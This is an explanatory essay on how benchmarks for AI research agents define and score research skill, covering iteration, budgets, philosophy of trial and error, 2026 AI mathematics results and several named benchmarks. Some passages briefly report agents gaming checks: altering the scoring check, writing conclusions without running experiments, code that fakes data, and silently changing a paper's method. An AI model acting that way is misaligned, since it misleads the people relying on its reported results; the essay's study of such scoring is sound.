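# Does research ability require trial and error? How benchmarks for AI research agents define and score research skill

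## What is in dispute when a benchmark tests research ability?

A research agent is an AI model that plans, writes code, runs experiments and acts on the results with little human help. Most research agents work on machine learning, where an experiment is a program that returns a number minutes or hours later. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring attempts, so that people can compare agents. In the usual task, the agent gets working but mediocre code and has to improve it toward a goal, such as higher accuracy or a shorter running time, within a limit on time or computation.

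Researchers disagree about whether a score on a benchmark task measures research skill. This is a question of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its designers say it measures. Much of the disagreement is about iteration, the cycle of trying something, seeing the result and trying again.

A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or scaffold in some papers), turns that text into action. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes this software as formatting the model's instructions, passing its requests to the right tools, adding the results to the conversation, and repeating until a stopping rule applies. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds that the harness also returns failed commands as readable errors, compresses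 a history that has grown too long, and keeps a list of remaining tasks. A benchmark score therefore reflects both the model and the harness. *FML-bench* (Zou, Lam and colleagues, 2026), a set of 18 machine-learning tasks, accounts for this by giving every agent the same code editor and the same tools for running experiments, so that agents differ only in how they choose what to try.

A run is one agent's complete attempt at one task. Within a run, the agent carries out trials, each a single candidate solution or experiment that yields a result. Usage varies, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls the whole attempt a "trial".

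### One cycle on a small task

In Andrej Karpathy's *autoresearch* (2026), an agent tries to improve the training of a small language model on a single graphics chip. The agent may edit one file, which holds the model's design and training procedure. It may not edit a second file, which prepares the data and computes the score. A human writes the third file, a page of instructions. Each experiment trains the model for five minutes and then measures the average number of bits it needs to encode each byte of validation text. Lower is better, because a model that predicts the text well needs fewer bits.

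Suppose the untouched program scores 1.000. The agent reads the code and suspects that the learning rate, which controls how much the model changes at each training step, is too low. It raises the rate and trains for five minutes. The score falls to 0.992, which is an improvement, so the agent keeps the change. Next it doubles the number of layers in the model. The score rises to 1.015, which is worse, so the agent undoes that change.

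The agent now has to decide what to do next, and the result of 1.015 could have several explanations. Extra depth may be a bad idea. Or depth may be fine, but the bigger model ran slowly and processed half as much text in its five minutes, in which case a deeper and narrower model might do well. Or the result may be partly noise, and a repeat would give a different result. Each explanation leads to a different third trial. Karpathy expects about 12 experiments an hour, so an agent left alone overnight makes roughly a hundred such choices.

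### Scores, budgets and repeated runs

The agent sees a validation score after each trial, and the best score from a hundred trials is partly luck. Suppose a hundred versions of the program are equally good, and each score has a small random error that follows a bell curve. The agent will pick the version with the highest score, which on average overstates that version's quality by about two and a half standard deviations of the error.

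Designers guard against this by basing the final result on a hidden test score, computed on data the agent never sees. *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) formalizes this arrangement as starting material, an objective, and two evaluators that apply the same objective to different evidence. The agent may consult the first evaluator freely, but an improvement counts as success only if it also appears on the second. In some benchmarks, the agent must produce any validation score itself. *AI Research Preference Models* (2026) describes a set-up in which the agent can choose whether to write code that estimates its own performance from the data it has.

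The budget is the limit on a run, and its unit affects which agents do well. Zou and colleagues allow 100 steps, where a step is one execution of the validation command, so an agent can deliberate between steps without using up its budget. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Slow Down*, set a target of 100 million tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes), so deliberation uses up the budget but waiting does not. Under a limit on clock time, like the 24 hours of Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, both use it up. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, combine a clock limit with 40 hours of computation on a single chip because, they argue, a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while extra chips only allow more experiments per round. A slow, careful agent could look excellent under the first of these budgets and poor under the others.

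Agents also vary from run to run, so evaluators repeat the task and report either the average score or the best-of-k, the highest score among k attempts. These can differ widely. If each run succeeds with probability p and the runs are independent, at least one of k succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^k$, so an agent that succeeds a fifth of the time will succeed at least once in eight runs about 83% of the time. The average describes what a user should expect from a single run, while best-of-k describes what they could get from k runs if they could recognise the best one. If the evaluator picked the best run using the hidden test score, ordinary users could not have made the same choice, because they don't have that score.

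Comparisons with humans need the same care. RE-Bench compares agents with human experts, but Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* that its 32-hour human result is the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, so nobody worked for 32 hours. Four attempts give four chances at a good idea, but the later ones don't build on what was learned in the earlier ones.

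### Four things called iteration

Independent sampling, the case just described, means making several attempts without using the results of the others, then keeping the best. In Karpathy's set-up, a hundred agents would each edit the original file once without seeing the others' results. The best score would still tend to improve with more attempts. When attempts are independent and equally good on average, the tenth has a one in ten chance of being the best so far, even though no agent has learned from earlier attempts. A rising curve of best scores is therefore weak evidence that an agent is learning.

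Feedback-based revision means choosing the next trial in light of earlier results, but systems differ widely in how much they use those results. A program that makes random edits, keeps whatever improves the score and starts again from there barely qualifies. An agent that works out why the deeper model failed uses much more of what the trial revealed. This difference was behind an argument over autoresearch. Kahn (2026) reports in *The Karpathy Loop* that critics thought Karpathy had rediscovered part of AutoML, an older family of automated methods that also respond to scores but tend to choose changes by random variation or evolutionary rules. Karpathy replied that his agent writes arbitrary code and learns from previous experiments.

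Many systems mix sampling and revision, for instance by growing a tree of partial solutions and working further on the promising branches. The distinction still matters for these systems because their designers have to decide how to split the budget between new branches and old ones.

Learning can also carry over from one task to the next. After working on sorting algorithms, an agent might start a data compression task with a better idea of when to stop polishing and try a new approach. Li and colleagues distinguish this from experience within a task and test the two differently. To test experience within a task, they wipe the agent's memory partway through a run, leave its current solution in place, and compare its next attempt with that of an agent whose memory is intact. To test learning across tasks, they have a model write down lessons from a completed task and give it those lessons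 before it starts another. A benchmark that begins every run with a blank memory cannot detect learning across tasks.

Finally, a researcher may revise the question. Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, distinguishes setting the research area, formulating and selecting a specific question within it, and selecting which outputs to report. In earlier demonstrations of automated research, Fujimura notes, people usually made the first and last of these decisions. Most benchmarks give the agent no say in the question because they use verifiable tasks, whose success a program can check quickly. An agent that alters the check has cheated. In open-ended research, the researcher partly decides the question, the method and the standard of success, so replacing a bad measure may be the most useful thing the researcher does. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026) uses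 the term "metric fixation" for the failure in which an agent optimizes a metric without questioning whether it is the right one.

### Three claims that need separate arguments

People who say that research requires trial and error may mean that discovery needs trials and can't come from thought alone. They may mean that skill at iterating is part of research ability. Or they may mean that a benchmark has to allow or reward iteration to measure research ability. People often argue for one of these claims and conclude another.

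A problem can require trials without requiring the solver to revise the plan after seeing a result. Suppose nine coins look identical, one is heavier than the rest, and the only instrument is a balance with two pans. The solver can't find the heavy coin by reasoning alone. One weighing has three possible outcomes, too few to tell nine coins apart, so the solver needs at least two. The usual method is adaptive. The solver weighs three coins against three others, works out which group of three contains the heavy one, then weighs two coins from that group against each other. But the solver could also lay the coins out in a three-by-three grid, weigh the top row against the bottom row, and then weigh the left column against the right column. The first weighing gives the heavy coin's row and the second gives its column, so the solver can choose both weighings in advance.

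If every coin placed on a pan now costs a pound, the grid method costs twelve pounds and the adaptive method eight. Skill at using the first result saves four pounds, though it isn't needed to find the coin. An examiner could test that skill without a balance, by telling the candidate that the left pan went down and asking which coins to weigh next. So in this puzzle, skill at iterating can be part of the ability, and a test with no iteration can still measure that skill well.

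Real research is messier than the coin example. Someone who picks the right next experiment from a tidy written record might do much worse thirty hours into a project, with half-broken code and their own earlier mistakes in the notes. Whether the written test predicts performance in a live project is an empirical question, and much of the case for letting agents iterate during a test depends on the answer.

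One of these claims can also hold where another fails. A person can derive the sum of the first n odd numbers by algebra, without trying any cases, but many people would find it faster by computing 1, 4, 9, guessing n², and then looking for a proof. Being good at this is surely part of being good at mathematics, so skill at iterating can matter even where discovery does not strictly require trials. A benchmark may also need to allow retries to measure something other than iteration, because a one-shot test gives a brilliant idea a score of zero if a misspelt variable name crashes the first attempt.

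A benchmark can also allow iteration without rewarding it. It can permit unlimited trials but give no credit for making them, or even penalize each one.

### Where designers stand

Some benchmarks treat iteration as central to research. *AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes scientific and engineering progress as a long iterative process and requires tasks that demand it, and Bespoke Labs builds its benchmark on the premise that open-ended research relies on iteration. Others value judgement that reduces the need for trials. Jaffe and Sherburn measure experimental taste, which is skill at choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them, by how little computation a researcher needs to match an expert's score. A third view is that only the result matters. *EvalResearchBench* (2026), which asks the agent to build an evaluation of other AI models, judges the submission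 "independently of the process that produced it". *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) instead scores how the agent uses evidence, by checking its log for whether its claims follow from experiments it ran, without looking at the outcome or an answer key.

The case for examining the process is that a final score reveals little. Li and colleagues observe that the same score can come from finding a good direction early or from a great deal of trial and error. Shi and colleagues point out that an agent that goes hours without improvement may be methodically eliminating dead ends or thrashing aimlessly. *Decision-Centric Research* (2026) points out that a bad result does not show that the agent's choices were bad, because a run can go wrong at any of several stages. A right answer can also mislead, because the agent may have remembered it. Zhang (2026), in *Are We Measuring Scientific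 Intelligence?*, therefore gives credit for a correct answer only if the agent also responds appropriately when the evidence is missing and changes its answer when the evidence is reversed.

These positions overlap. AutoLab's score depends on the final product, and the researchers in TasteVal iterate from start to finish. Suppose two overnight runs on Karpathy's task both end at 0.970, one after ninety trials and the other after twelve. In the shorter run, the agent's notes credit the gain to one change, but the agent only tested that change together with three others. A scorer who looks only at results would rate the runs equally. One who penalizes each trial would score the shorter run much higher, and one who cares about evidence would mark it down however few trials it took. A designer who thinks iteration is central might object that the task should have required more than twelve trials.

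## Is trial and error necessary for discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument that discovery requires trial and error, in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) and *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963). Observations can disprove a general theory but never prove it, since one black swan disproves the claim that all swans are white, while no number of white swans proves it. Popper concluded that science grows when people make bold guesses and then try hard to show that they are wrong, which he called the method of trial and error.

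The argument is about which theories survive, not where they come from. Popper thought there was no logical method for having new ideas. He also didn't require every test to be physical. In *Objective Knowledge* (1972), he compared an amoeba with Einstein. Both learn by eliminating errors, but the amoeba may die from its mistakes, while a scientist can write down a theory, criticise it and reject it if it fails.

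In 1960, the psychologist Donald Campbell made the stronger claim that every real gain in knowledge comes from blind variation and selective retention, the process by which evolution works. This process requires a way to produce variations, a consistent way to select among them, and a way to preserve the ones selected. Campbell called a series of trials blind if a correct trial is no more likely at one point than at another, and if a trial that follows a failure does not correct that failure. Blind trials need not be random. A radar beam that sweeps the horizon in a fixed order is blind because the position of the ship it will find has no influence on where it points.

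That last condition makes Campbell's process more like independent sampling than feedback-based revision. When people seem to correct their errors, Campbell argued, some substitute process must be carrying on the blind search at another level. For example, a person can look for a door instead of groping along the wall, but evolution produced the eye by blind variation.

The statistician George Box saw correction as central to science. In the essay *Science and Statistics*, Box (1976) described a loop in which facts suggest a tentative theory, the scientist deduces what should follow from it, and any discrepancy with the data leads to a modified theory. Box wrote that learning comes from "a motivated iteration between theory and practice", not from speculation alone or from piling up facts. A discrepancy can also suggest how to modify the theory. If a chemist fits a straight line to yield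 against temperature, and the measurements fall below the line at both ends and above it in the middle, the chemist learns that the line is wrong and that a curve with a peak might be right. Box (1979) argued that because nobody can allow for every contingency in advance, an investigator has to start with a tentative model and look for where it fails.

### How blind is the search?

Critics of Campbell mostly attacked the word "blind". The philosopher Paul Thagard (1980) objected that scientists look for hypotheses that would explain a particular puzzle, whereas genes do not mutate to solve a problem. The psychologist Robert Sternberg (1998) argued that creative people use what they know to pick promising directions.

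A four-digit lock illustrates the disagreement. A thief who tries all 10,000 codes in a fixed order needs about 5,000 tries on average. A thief who knows that many people use a birthday tries the 366 dates first and, if the code is a date, finds it in about 180 tries on average. The second thief doesn't know the code but isn't searching blindly either. Campbell could reply that someone once had to learn about birthdays by trying codes, and that the thief still searches blindly among the dates. Both points may be correct. But Campbell would then be making a claim about the whole history of lock-picking rather than about this thief, and he would be conceding that someone who inherits the results of other people's trials may need very few of their own.

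In his slides *Creativity as Blind Variation and Selective Retention* (2021), Dean Keith Simonton, the psychologist who has defended Campbell at greatest length, treats Campbell's theory as both a philosophical proposition and a psychological hypothesis. He argues that each supports the other. The philosophical proposition is hard to reject, because someone who could foresee the answer would not be discovering it. The psychological hypothesis is that thinkers generate variants without knowing which will work, and this needs evidence.

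Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, blamed the long stalemate on both sides' failure to define their terms. He gave each idea three values between 0 and 1: the probability p that the thinker initially produces it, its eventual usefulness u, and the thinker's prior knowledge v of that usefulness. Sightedness is then $s = puv$, and creativity is the product of originality, usefulness and surprise, $c = (1-p)\,u\,(1-v)$. If a fully useful idea (u = 1) has p and v both at 0.9, its sightedness is 0.81 and its creativity is 0.01. If p and v are both 0.1, its sightedness is 0.01 and its creativity is 0.81. A useless idea (u = 0) scores zero on both, so blindness does not guarantee creativity, and someone still has to select the useful ideas.

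This clarifies the terms, but the result that creative ideas are unsighted follows from how Simonton defined creativity. The result doesn't show how many trials a knowledgeable person needs.

### Search guided by knowledge

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon studied that question more directly. In *Human Problem Solving* (1972) they described thinking as a search through possible states of a problem, in which the solver uses rules of thumb and background knowledge to skip most of the possibilities. One of their puzzles was DONALD + GERALD = ROBERT, where each letter stands for a different digit and D is 5. The other nine letters can take the remaining digits in 362,880 ways, but the puzzle can be solved without testing a single complete assignment. In the right-hand column 5 + 5 makes 10, so T is 0 with 1 to carry. In another column O + E gives O again, which is possible only if E is 0 or 9.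 T is already 0, so E must be 9. More steps like these lead to 526485 + 197485 = 723970. The people Newell and Simon recorded, however, followed wrong assumptions for a while before abandoning them.

Klahr and Dunbar (1988), in *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning*, wanted a task that also required experiments, unlike an addition puzzle, which contains everything the solver needs. They taught 20 adults to program BigTrak, a toy robot tank with a keypad, and then asked them to find out what one unexplained key, marked RPT, did. Participants had to think aloud while they wrote and ran test programs. RPT 3 repeated the last three instructions once, but many participants supposed that the number set how many times the whole program would repeat.

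Nineteen of the 20 found the rule within the 45 minutes allowed. Seven people, whom Klahr and Dunbar called Theorists, thought of the right rule by searching memory, before their results implied it. The other 13, the Experimenters, ran tests without a definite hypothesis and generalised from what they saw. Theorists took 11.4 minutes on average and ran about nine experiments with the key, while Experimenters took 24.5 minutes and ran about 18.

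Nobody assigned the Theorists to their group, so they may simply have been quicker people. A second study helps with this problem. Klahr and Dunbar asked ten new participants to list possible rules before touching the robot, and this group then needed far fewer experiments than the first. Some of them named the correct rule in advance. The others discovered it only by generalising from experiments. Klahr and Dunbar concluded that discovery is a search through two spaces at once, one of hypotheses and one of experiments, an idea they developed from earlier work by Simon and Glenn Lea. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* (Schunn and Klahr, 1995) added two more spaces, one of ways to represent data and one of kinds of experiment.

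Knowledge replaced only roughly half of the trials in the first study. The Theorists had the right rule in mind but still had to press the key, because the robot's maker could have chosen a different rule.

### When adapting to results helps

With the nine coins, choosing the second weighing after seeing the result of the first saved a few pounds. Adapting can save far more than that, or nothing at all. Suppose a cut-off lies at one of 1,024 positions, and the only permitted question is "is it above x?". An adaptive questioner asks about the middle, discards half the positions and repeats. After ten questions one position remains, because $2^{10} = 1024$. A questioner who must fix the whole list beforehand needs 1,023 questions, because each pair of neighbouring positions needs its own question. For example, only "is it above 500?" can tell position 500 from position 501.

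Now suppose the questioner can ask about any set of positions. The questioner numbers the positions from 0 to 1,023, writes each number with ten binary digits, and asks whether each digit of the unknown position's number is a 1. These ten questions can be fixed in advance, and adapting them to earlier answers doesn't reduce the number needed. Although the unknown is the same in both versions, adapting reduces the number of questions by a factor of a hundred in the first and not at all in the second, because the two versions allow different questions.

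A middle option is to send a batch of "above x?" questions and read all the answers before preparing the next batch. With two batches, the first 31 questions divide the range into 32 blocks of 32, and another 31 find the position within the right block.

| Rounds of questions | Total questions needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 3 | 28 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 |

Most of the saving comes from the first chance to see results. Someone who can ask many questions at once but must wait a week for the answers would probably choose two or three rounds over ten.

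Statisticians find the same dependence in real experiments. When a response is a straight-line function of the settings and the noise is constant, the uncertainty of the estimated coefficients is $\sigma^2 (X^\top X)^{-1}$, where X lists the settings and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. This formula does not include the measured results, so an experimenter who wants precise coefficients can choose the best settings before measuring anything. If the experimenter is looking for the peak of a curve, the most informative settings lie near the peak. Its location is unknown at the start, so early results help in choosing later settings.

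Pooled blood testing, which the economist Robert Dorfman proposed in 1943, falls in between. If exactly one of 1,024 samples is infected, ten pools fixed in advance can identify it by the binary trick. If several are infected, their signals overlap. To guarantee finding them all, a fixed plan needs pools roughly in proportion to the square of the number infected, while an adaptive plan needs them roughly in proportion to the number itself.

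Box saw this in practice at the chemical company ICI. Agricultural statisticians wait until harvest for a field trial's results, so they have good reason to plan one large experiment carefully, but a chemical plant returns results within days or hours. Box recalled that ICI needed statistics suited to an investigation that was "not static, but dynamic". The response surface methods that he and K. B. Wilson published in 1951 work in rounds. The experimenter runs a small planned batch, estimates which direction improves the yield, then moves that way and runs another batch. Jaffe and Sherburn used similar reasoning when they gave researchers in TasteVal more time instead of more chips.

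### Mathematics as a test case

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher influenced by Popper, argued in *Proofs and Refutations* that mathematicians make and refute conjectures too, even though a proof may need no observation of the world. His main example was the rule that the number of corners of a solid, minus its edges, plus its faces, always equals 2. A cube gives 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a cube-shaped hollow inside gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A mathematician can work this out without building the hollow cube, and then has to repair either the rule or the definition of a solid.

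In 2026 AI systems supplied many more cases. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) describes the leading systems as superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results, from a model it had not made public. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, its premium service. Nearly all of the results came from a single agent answering a single prompt, according to *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the blogger thezvi (2026), quotes a line of the prompt, which told the model that it was meant to resolve the problem even if it was "open".

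The model tried about 4,000 problems, so it did more trial and error than the figures of three hours and one prompt suggest. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 results as full solutions and another 27% as solutions of special cases. The three-hour average excludes failures, and if those took as long as the successes, OpenAI spent about 32 hours of computing per result. It has not released data on which problems the model failed to solve (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems*, 2026). Willison (2026) had noticed a similar omission in August, when OpenAI announced ten results at under $2,000 each without giving the number of failures.

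The 4,000 attempts are still poor evidence for Popper or Campbell. A failure on one problem need not help with the next, and the attempts show which problems the model can solve but not how it solves them. Evidence for trial and error would have to come from within each attempt, and there is little record of what happened there. OpenAI published summaries of the model's reasoning for ten of the October results. Leech and colleagues object to calling these "reasoning traces" because they are compressed summaries. For the August results, eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* describes the published walkthroughs as the model's own reconstructions of how the ideas developed. A reconstruction can easily omit dead ends, so outsiders can't tell how many approaches the model abandoned.

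More is public about the work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth fluid motion can break down. OpenAI proved in September 2026 that it can. International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours* reports that nearly 100 agents first worked for about 50 hours on the related Euler equations. Then about 10,000 agents worked on Navier–Stokes for 88 hours and exchanged 2.7 million messages. According to CNN's *OpenAI says it has solved one of math’s ‘Millennium Problems’*, the agents could also run code and read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have tried numerical cases. The message count doesn't measure the number of trials, and some messages were presumably for coordination, but such a large search very likely included failed approaches.

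The work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed, looks more like search guided by knowledge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, by thezvi, reproduces the November announcement, in which the mathematician Levent Alpöge recalls combining two ideas in a simplified "toy" setting and steering Anthropic's model Claude toward the analogous real one. Claude then went far ahead of him. The toy setting showed them where to look, much as memory did for Klahr and Dunbar's Theorists.

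In *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, Gowers (2026) observed in August that nearly all the most famous problems AI had solved were ones where it could generate many candidates and test them, as in a hunt for counterexamples, though models could find hard proofs as well. He also warned that this category is hard to define. For example, Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some N is a sum of three primes. That N is formally a counterexample to the claim that for every N, some larger odd number is not such a sum. But nobody would describe his work as finding a counterexample, because all the difficulty lay in the general argument.

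The October results gave little support to the suspicion that AI's success depends on problems where a solver can propose objects and test each one. Leech and colleagues count only 78 of the 372, or 21%, as counterexamples. But this share doesn't show how much trial and error went into the general proofs.

Mathematics also has an unusually good means of selection. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and according to Leech and colleagues, 42% of the October results have a complete Lean proof. Singal's *The Strange, Dark Tale* (2026) recounts that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean for the Riemann hypothesis, and that a day later the organisations that maintain Lean and its main library declared full confidence in the proof. The computer does not check whether someone translated the question into Lean correctly. Left to Solve, a website where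 volunteers' agents work on open problems, keeps a separate category for valid proofs of wrongly stated problems, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*.

### Trials in thought and trials in the world

Models can work through failed ideas in their reasoning, without running code or experiments. Elliot Glazer read the reasoning of o3-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, on mathematics problems and found a long internal dialogue in which the model caught its own errors and backtracked. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* describes how OpenAI's model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad worked through proofs for hours without external aids.

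If backtracking of this kind counts as trial and error, the claim that discovery requires trial and error is plausible in almost every field, including mathematics. The claim still rules out making discoveries by following fixed steps and discarding no ideas, as one does in long division. But it becomes very hard to test. A mathematician who reports a sudden insight may have rejected a dozen ideas without noticing, and whenever the visible search seems guided, a defender can cite Campbell's allowance for blind search "at another level" and argue that the trial and error happened there. On this reading, the claim also has no bearing on whether a researcher needs a laboratory.

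If only trials in the world count, discovery doesn't always require trial and error, since a person or a model can find a mathematical proof by thought alone. But when two theories fit everything known and disagree about the next measurement, thought alone can't settle which is right. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* makes this point about physics. This shows only that somebody must make the measurement. Whether they should also choose it in the light of earlier results depends on the questions available and the downside of waiting, as with the cut-off.

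A measurement adds a fact that the thinker could not have derived from what they already knew, whereas a calculation works out a consequence of that knowledge. An error message from Lean is like the result of a calculation in this respect, even though it comes from outside the model.

A machine-learning training run is a calculation, even though it resembles a laboratory experiment. The code, the data and the random starting values determine the score, apart from small variations in how the hardware runs. In principle, an agent on Karpathy's task could work out that doubling the layers would raise the score to 1.015 without training anything. But an exact answer would require about as much arithmetic as the training itself, so the agent runs the program. A good enough estimate might take much less arithmetic, and how well people and models can make such estimates is an empirical question.

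This also affects what a count of trials means. Under Zou and colleagues' budget, an agent that rejects nine ideas in its reasoning and runs the tenth uses one step, while an agent that runs all ten uses ten. The first agent may have done as much trial and error as the second, or it may have rejected the best idea without finding out.

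## How do designers break research into measurable skills?

A benchmark can only score what an agent leaves behind, such as files, numbers and a log of commands. To judge research ability from these, designers have to divide research into parts and decide what counts as evidence of each.

Some designers divide research by stage of work. *EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes experiments from published papers and grades the design, the code and the conclusion separately. *ARE-bench* (Lin, Ren and colleagues, 2026) collects requests that researchers made to AI agents during real projects, and labels the demands of each request using seven stages, from literature survey to writing. *Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) instead divides research by how much independence it takes, with separate levels for an intern, an assistant and a scientist.

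*BBQ-Bench* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang) isolates the skill of working out a hidden rule by choosing what to test. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) sets whole research tasks, in which the agent has to get from an idea to a measured result. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li and colleagues) also sets whole tasks, then computes three separate measures from the record of each run.

| Benchmark | What the agent receives | What it must produce | Who or what grades it |
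|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-Bench, Kon and colleagues | A research question, an outline of the method, and a paper's code without the key scripts | An experimental design, code changes and a conclusion | A language model that compares the answer with the paper's, and a program that runs the code |
| ARE-bench, Lin and colleagues | A request, a summary of earlier decisions, and the project's files as they stood at that moment | The requested files, 2.5 on average | A language model with a hidden checklist |
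| Intern level, Wang and colleagues | Instructions and a prepared computing environment | A finished task | Test scripts |
| BBQ-Bench, Wu and colleagues | Access to a hidden function, sometimes with a few examples | Correct predictions for a set of test inputs | A check against the function's true outputs |
| ResearchGym, Garikaparthi and colleagues | A paper's data, baseline methods and scoring code, without the paper's own method | A method that beats the baselines | The paper's scoring code |
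| *Beyond Final Scores*, Li and colleagues | Correct but mediocre code | Better code, saved after every iteration | An automatic scorer, and fixed rules applied to the log |

### Stages of work

Kon and colleagues drew 461 tasks from 51 papers presented in 2024 at NeurIPS and ICLR, two leading machine-learning conferences. The agents they tested in 2025 scored 20–35% on individual parts such as the design or the code, but the best of them produced a complete, working experiment only 0.5% of the time. Part of that drop is expected, because an agent that does each of four things right a third of the time, independently, does all four right about 1% of the time. Kon and colleagues defend the strict score by arguing that partial scores can be misleading. An agent can write a plausible conclusion without running an experiment, and code that fakes its data may still run. Much stronger models have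 since replaced the ones they tested, so the figures are out of date, but the gap between partial and complete success remains.

ARE-bench, from November 2026, is another example. Its 75 tasks each have about 16 yes-or-no checklist items. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, the strongest of seven models, passed 92.7% of items but passed every item on only 66.2% of tasks. If its failures were independent, it would have passed all 16 items on only about 30% of tasks. The failures must cluster in certain tasks, so a 16-item checklist gives much less information than 16 independent tests would.

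Lin and colleagues label every item with one of 207 narrow kinds of work, such as designing a control or writing a unit test. They group these into 33 broader requirements and then into the seven stages. On average across the models, agents passed 86% of tasks on preparing data and software, 71% on coding, 59% on design and 57% on running experiments. Lin and colleagues suggest that agents find coding easier because a failing program gives direct feedback, whereas designing an experiment requires judging whether it can answer the question.

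That may be right, but the scoring also affects the order of the stages. An agent passes a stage only if it passes every item in it. The data and software stage has an average of 2.3 items in the tasks that include it, while the writing stage has 8.6. If failures were independent, the pass rates would correspond to about 94% per item for data and software, 95% for writing and 88% for analysis. Analysis would then be the hardest stage, although agents pass it more often than writing, design or running experiments. Failures do cluster, so this correction is too strong, but the number of items probably still explains some of the difference between stages.

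ARE-bench is more convincing on a skill that earlier benchmarks mostly missed, respecting earlier decisions that are not repeated in the current request. In one task, the agent has to repair a program that learns to match photographs with three-dimensional scans. In two runs, the agent got training working again, but in one of them it also replaced a distance in the paper's formula with the squared distance and simplified how the program labelled overlapping regions. That program worked but no longer implemented the paper's method, and the run passed 16 of 20 items. A test that checked only whether training resumed would have rated the two runs equally.

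Three of the models passed about 69% of tasks when Lin and colleagues counted only the explicit request and general good practice. When they added requirements from earlier decisions and project files, the three fell to 40%, 32% and 28%. A longer checklist always lowers a strict score, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the added requirements measure something new. But they also separated three models that had been within half a point of each other, which suggests that they do.

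### Levels of independence

Wang and colleagues have released only the intern level of their planned series. Its 82 tasks come from researchers' own experience with AI agents and are meant to be easy for people but hard for agents. In one task, the agent reviews a manuscript with fabricated data, in which all the reported results end in the same digits. Only one of the 16 combinations of model and harness detected the fabrication: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in the company's own harness, Claude Code. In another harness, the same model listed smaller flaws but missed the fabrication. Across all the tasks, however, Opus 4.7 passed 62.2% in Claude Code and 68.3% in a minimal harness called mini-SWE-agent, the highest score of any combination.

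Each intern task also has a level. About a third require the agent to follow an established workflow, 27% require innovation, and 13% are labeled open-ended. The open-ended label is hard to accept because almost all the tasks take agents less than ten minutes, and the designers have to fix the standard of success in advance so that a script can decide whether the answer passes.

Wang and colleagues say they avoided language-model judges to keep the results reproducible, and they acknowledge that matching patterns in the answers made the tests less robust. They plan to use model judges for some open-ended questions at the assistant level. That would reduce the reliance on pattern matching but introduce the disagreements between judges described below.

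### One skill on its own

BBQ-Bench has 20 hidden functions. One tests whether a number is prime, and another computes 3a − 10b + 5c. In each round, the model submits inputs, sees the outputs and updates a page of notes. It then predicts the outputs for a set of test inputs, and solves the task if it gets them all right. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did best of ten models, with 92.5%, and several models beat a group of 12 first-year students at MIT. Gemini found 3a − 10b + 5c in three queries, one for each coefficient.

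Errors of method are easy to see in tasks this simple. One function moves the alphabetically earliest letter of a string one place forward in the alphabet, the next earliest two places, and so on. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, kept submitting strings that were already in alphabetical order. It inferred that a letter's position in the string determined how far it moved, which was true of every string the model had tried. When the model later submitted an unsorted string, it failed to detect that the result contradicted its rule.

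Wu and colleagues then ran a follow-up on the same function. Given only the starting examples, GPT-4.1 guessed the rule in 13 of 200 attempts. When it could also gather its own data, it was right in 4 of 182 rounds. Deleting its notes between rounds did not help (1 of 219), so they concluded that the extra data was hurting its performance. This is only one old model on one function, too little to generalise from, but it shows that a model can do worse when it chooses experiments than when it guesses without them. A test that reports only whether the model succeeded would not show this difference.

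### The whole loop

Garikaparthi and colleagues started with 1,387 highlighted conference papers from 2025 and kept five. To turn each paper into a task, they removed the new method from the code and left the data, the older methods and the scoring program. One task is continual learning, in which a model has to learn new categories without forgetting old ones. The five tasks have 39 sub-tasks, mostly the same problem on different data. The agent had 12 hours, $10 of model use and restricted web search.

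An agent based on GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of 2025, attempted each task three times. It beat the strongest baseline in one of 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results.

The one successful run, on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time-series data, also beat the published method, but that success depends on how one combines two measures. On the first, the agent scored 0.589, against 0.448 for the baseline and 0.463 for the published method. On the second, it scored 0.525, below the baseline's 0.573 and the published method's 0.602. The reported 11.5% improvement over the baseline is the average of a 31% gain and an 8% loss. The agent did find a useful new method, but a reviewer would probably call the result mixed.

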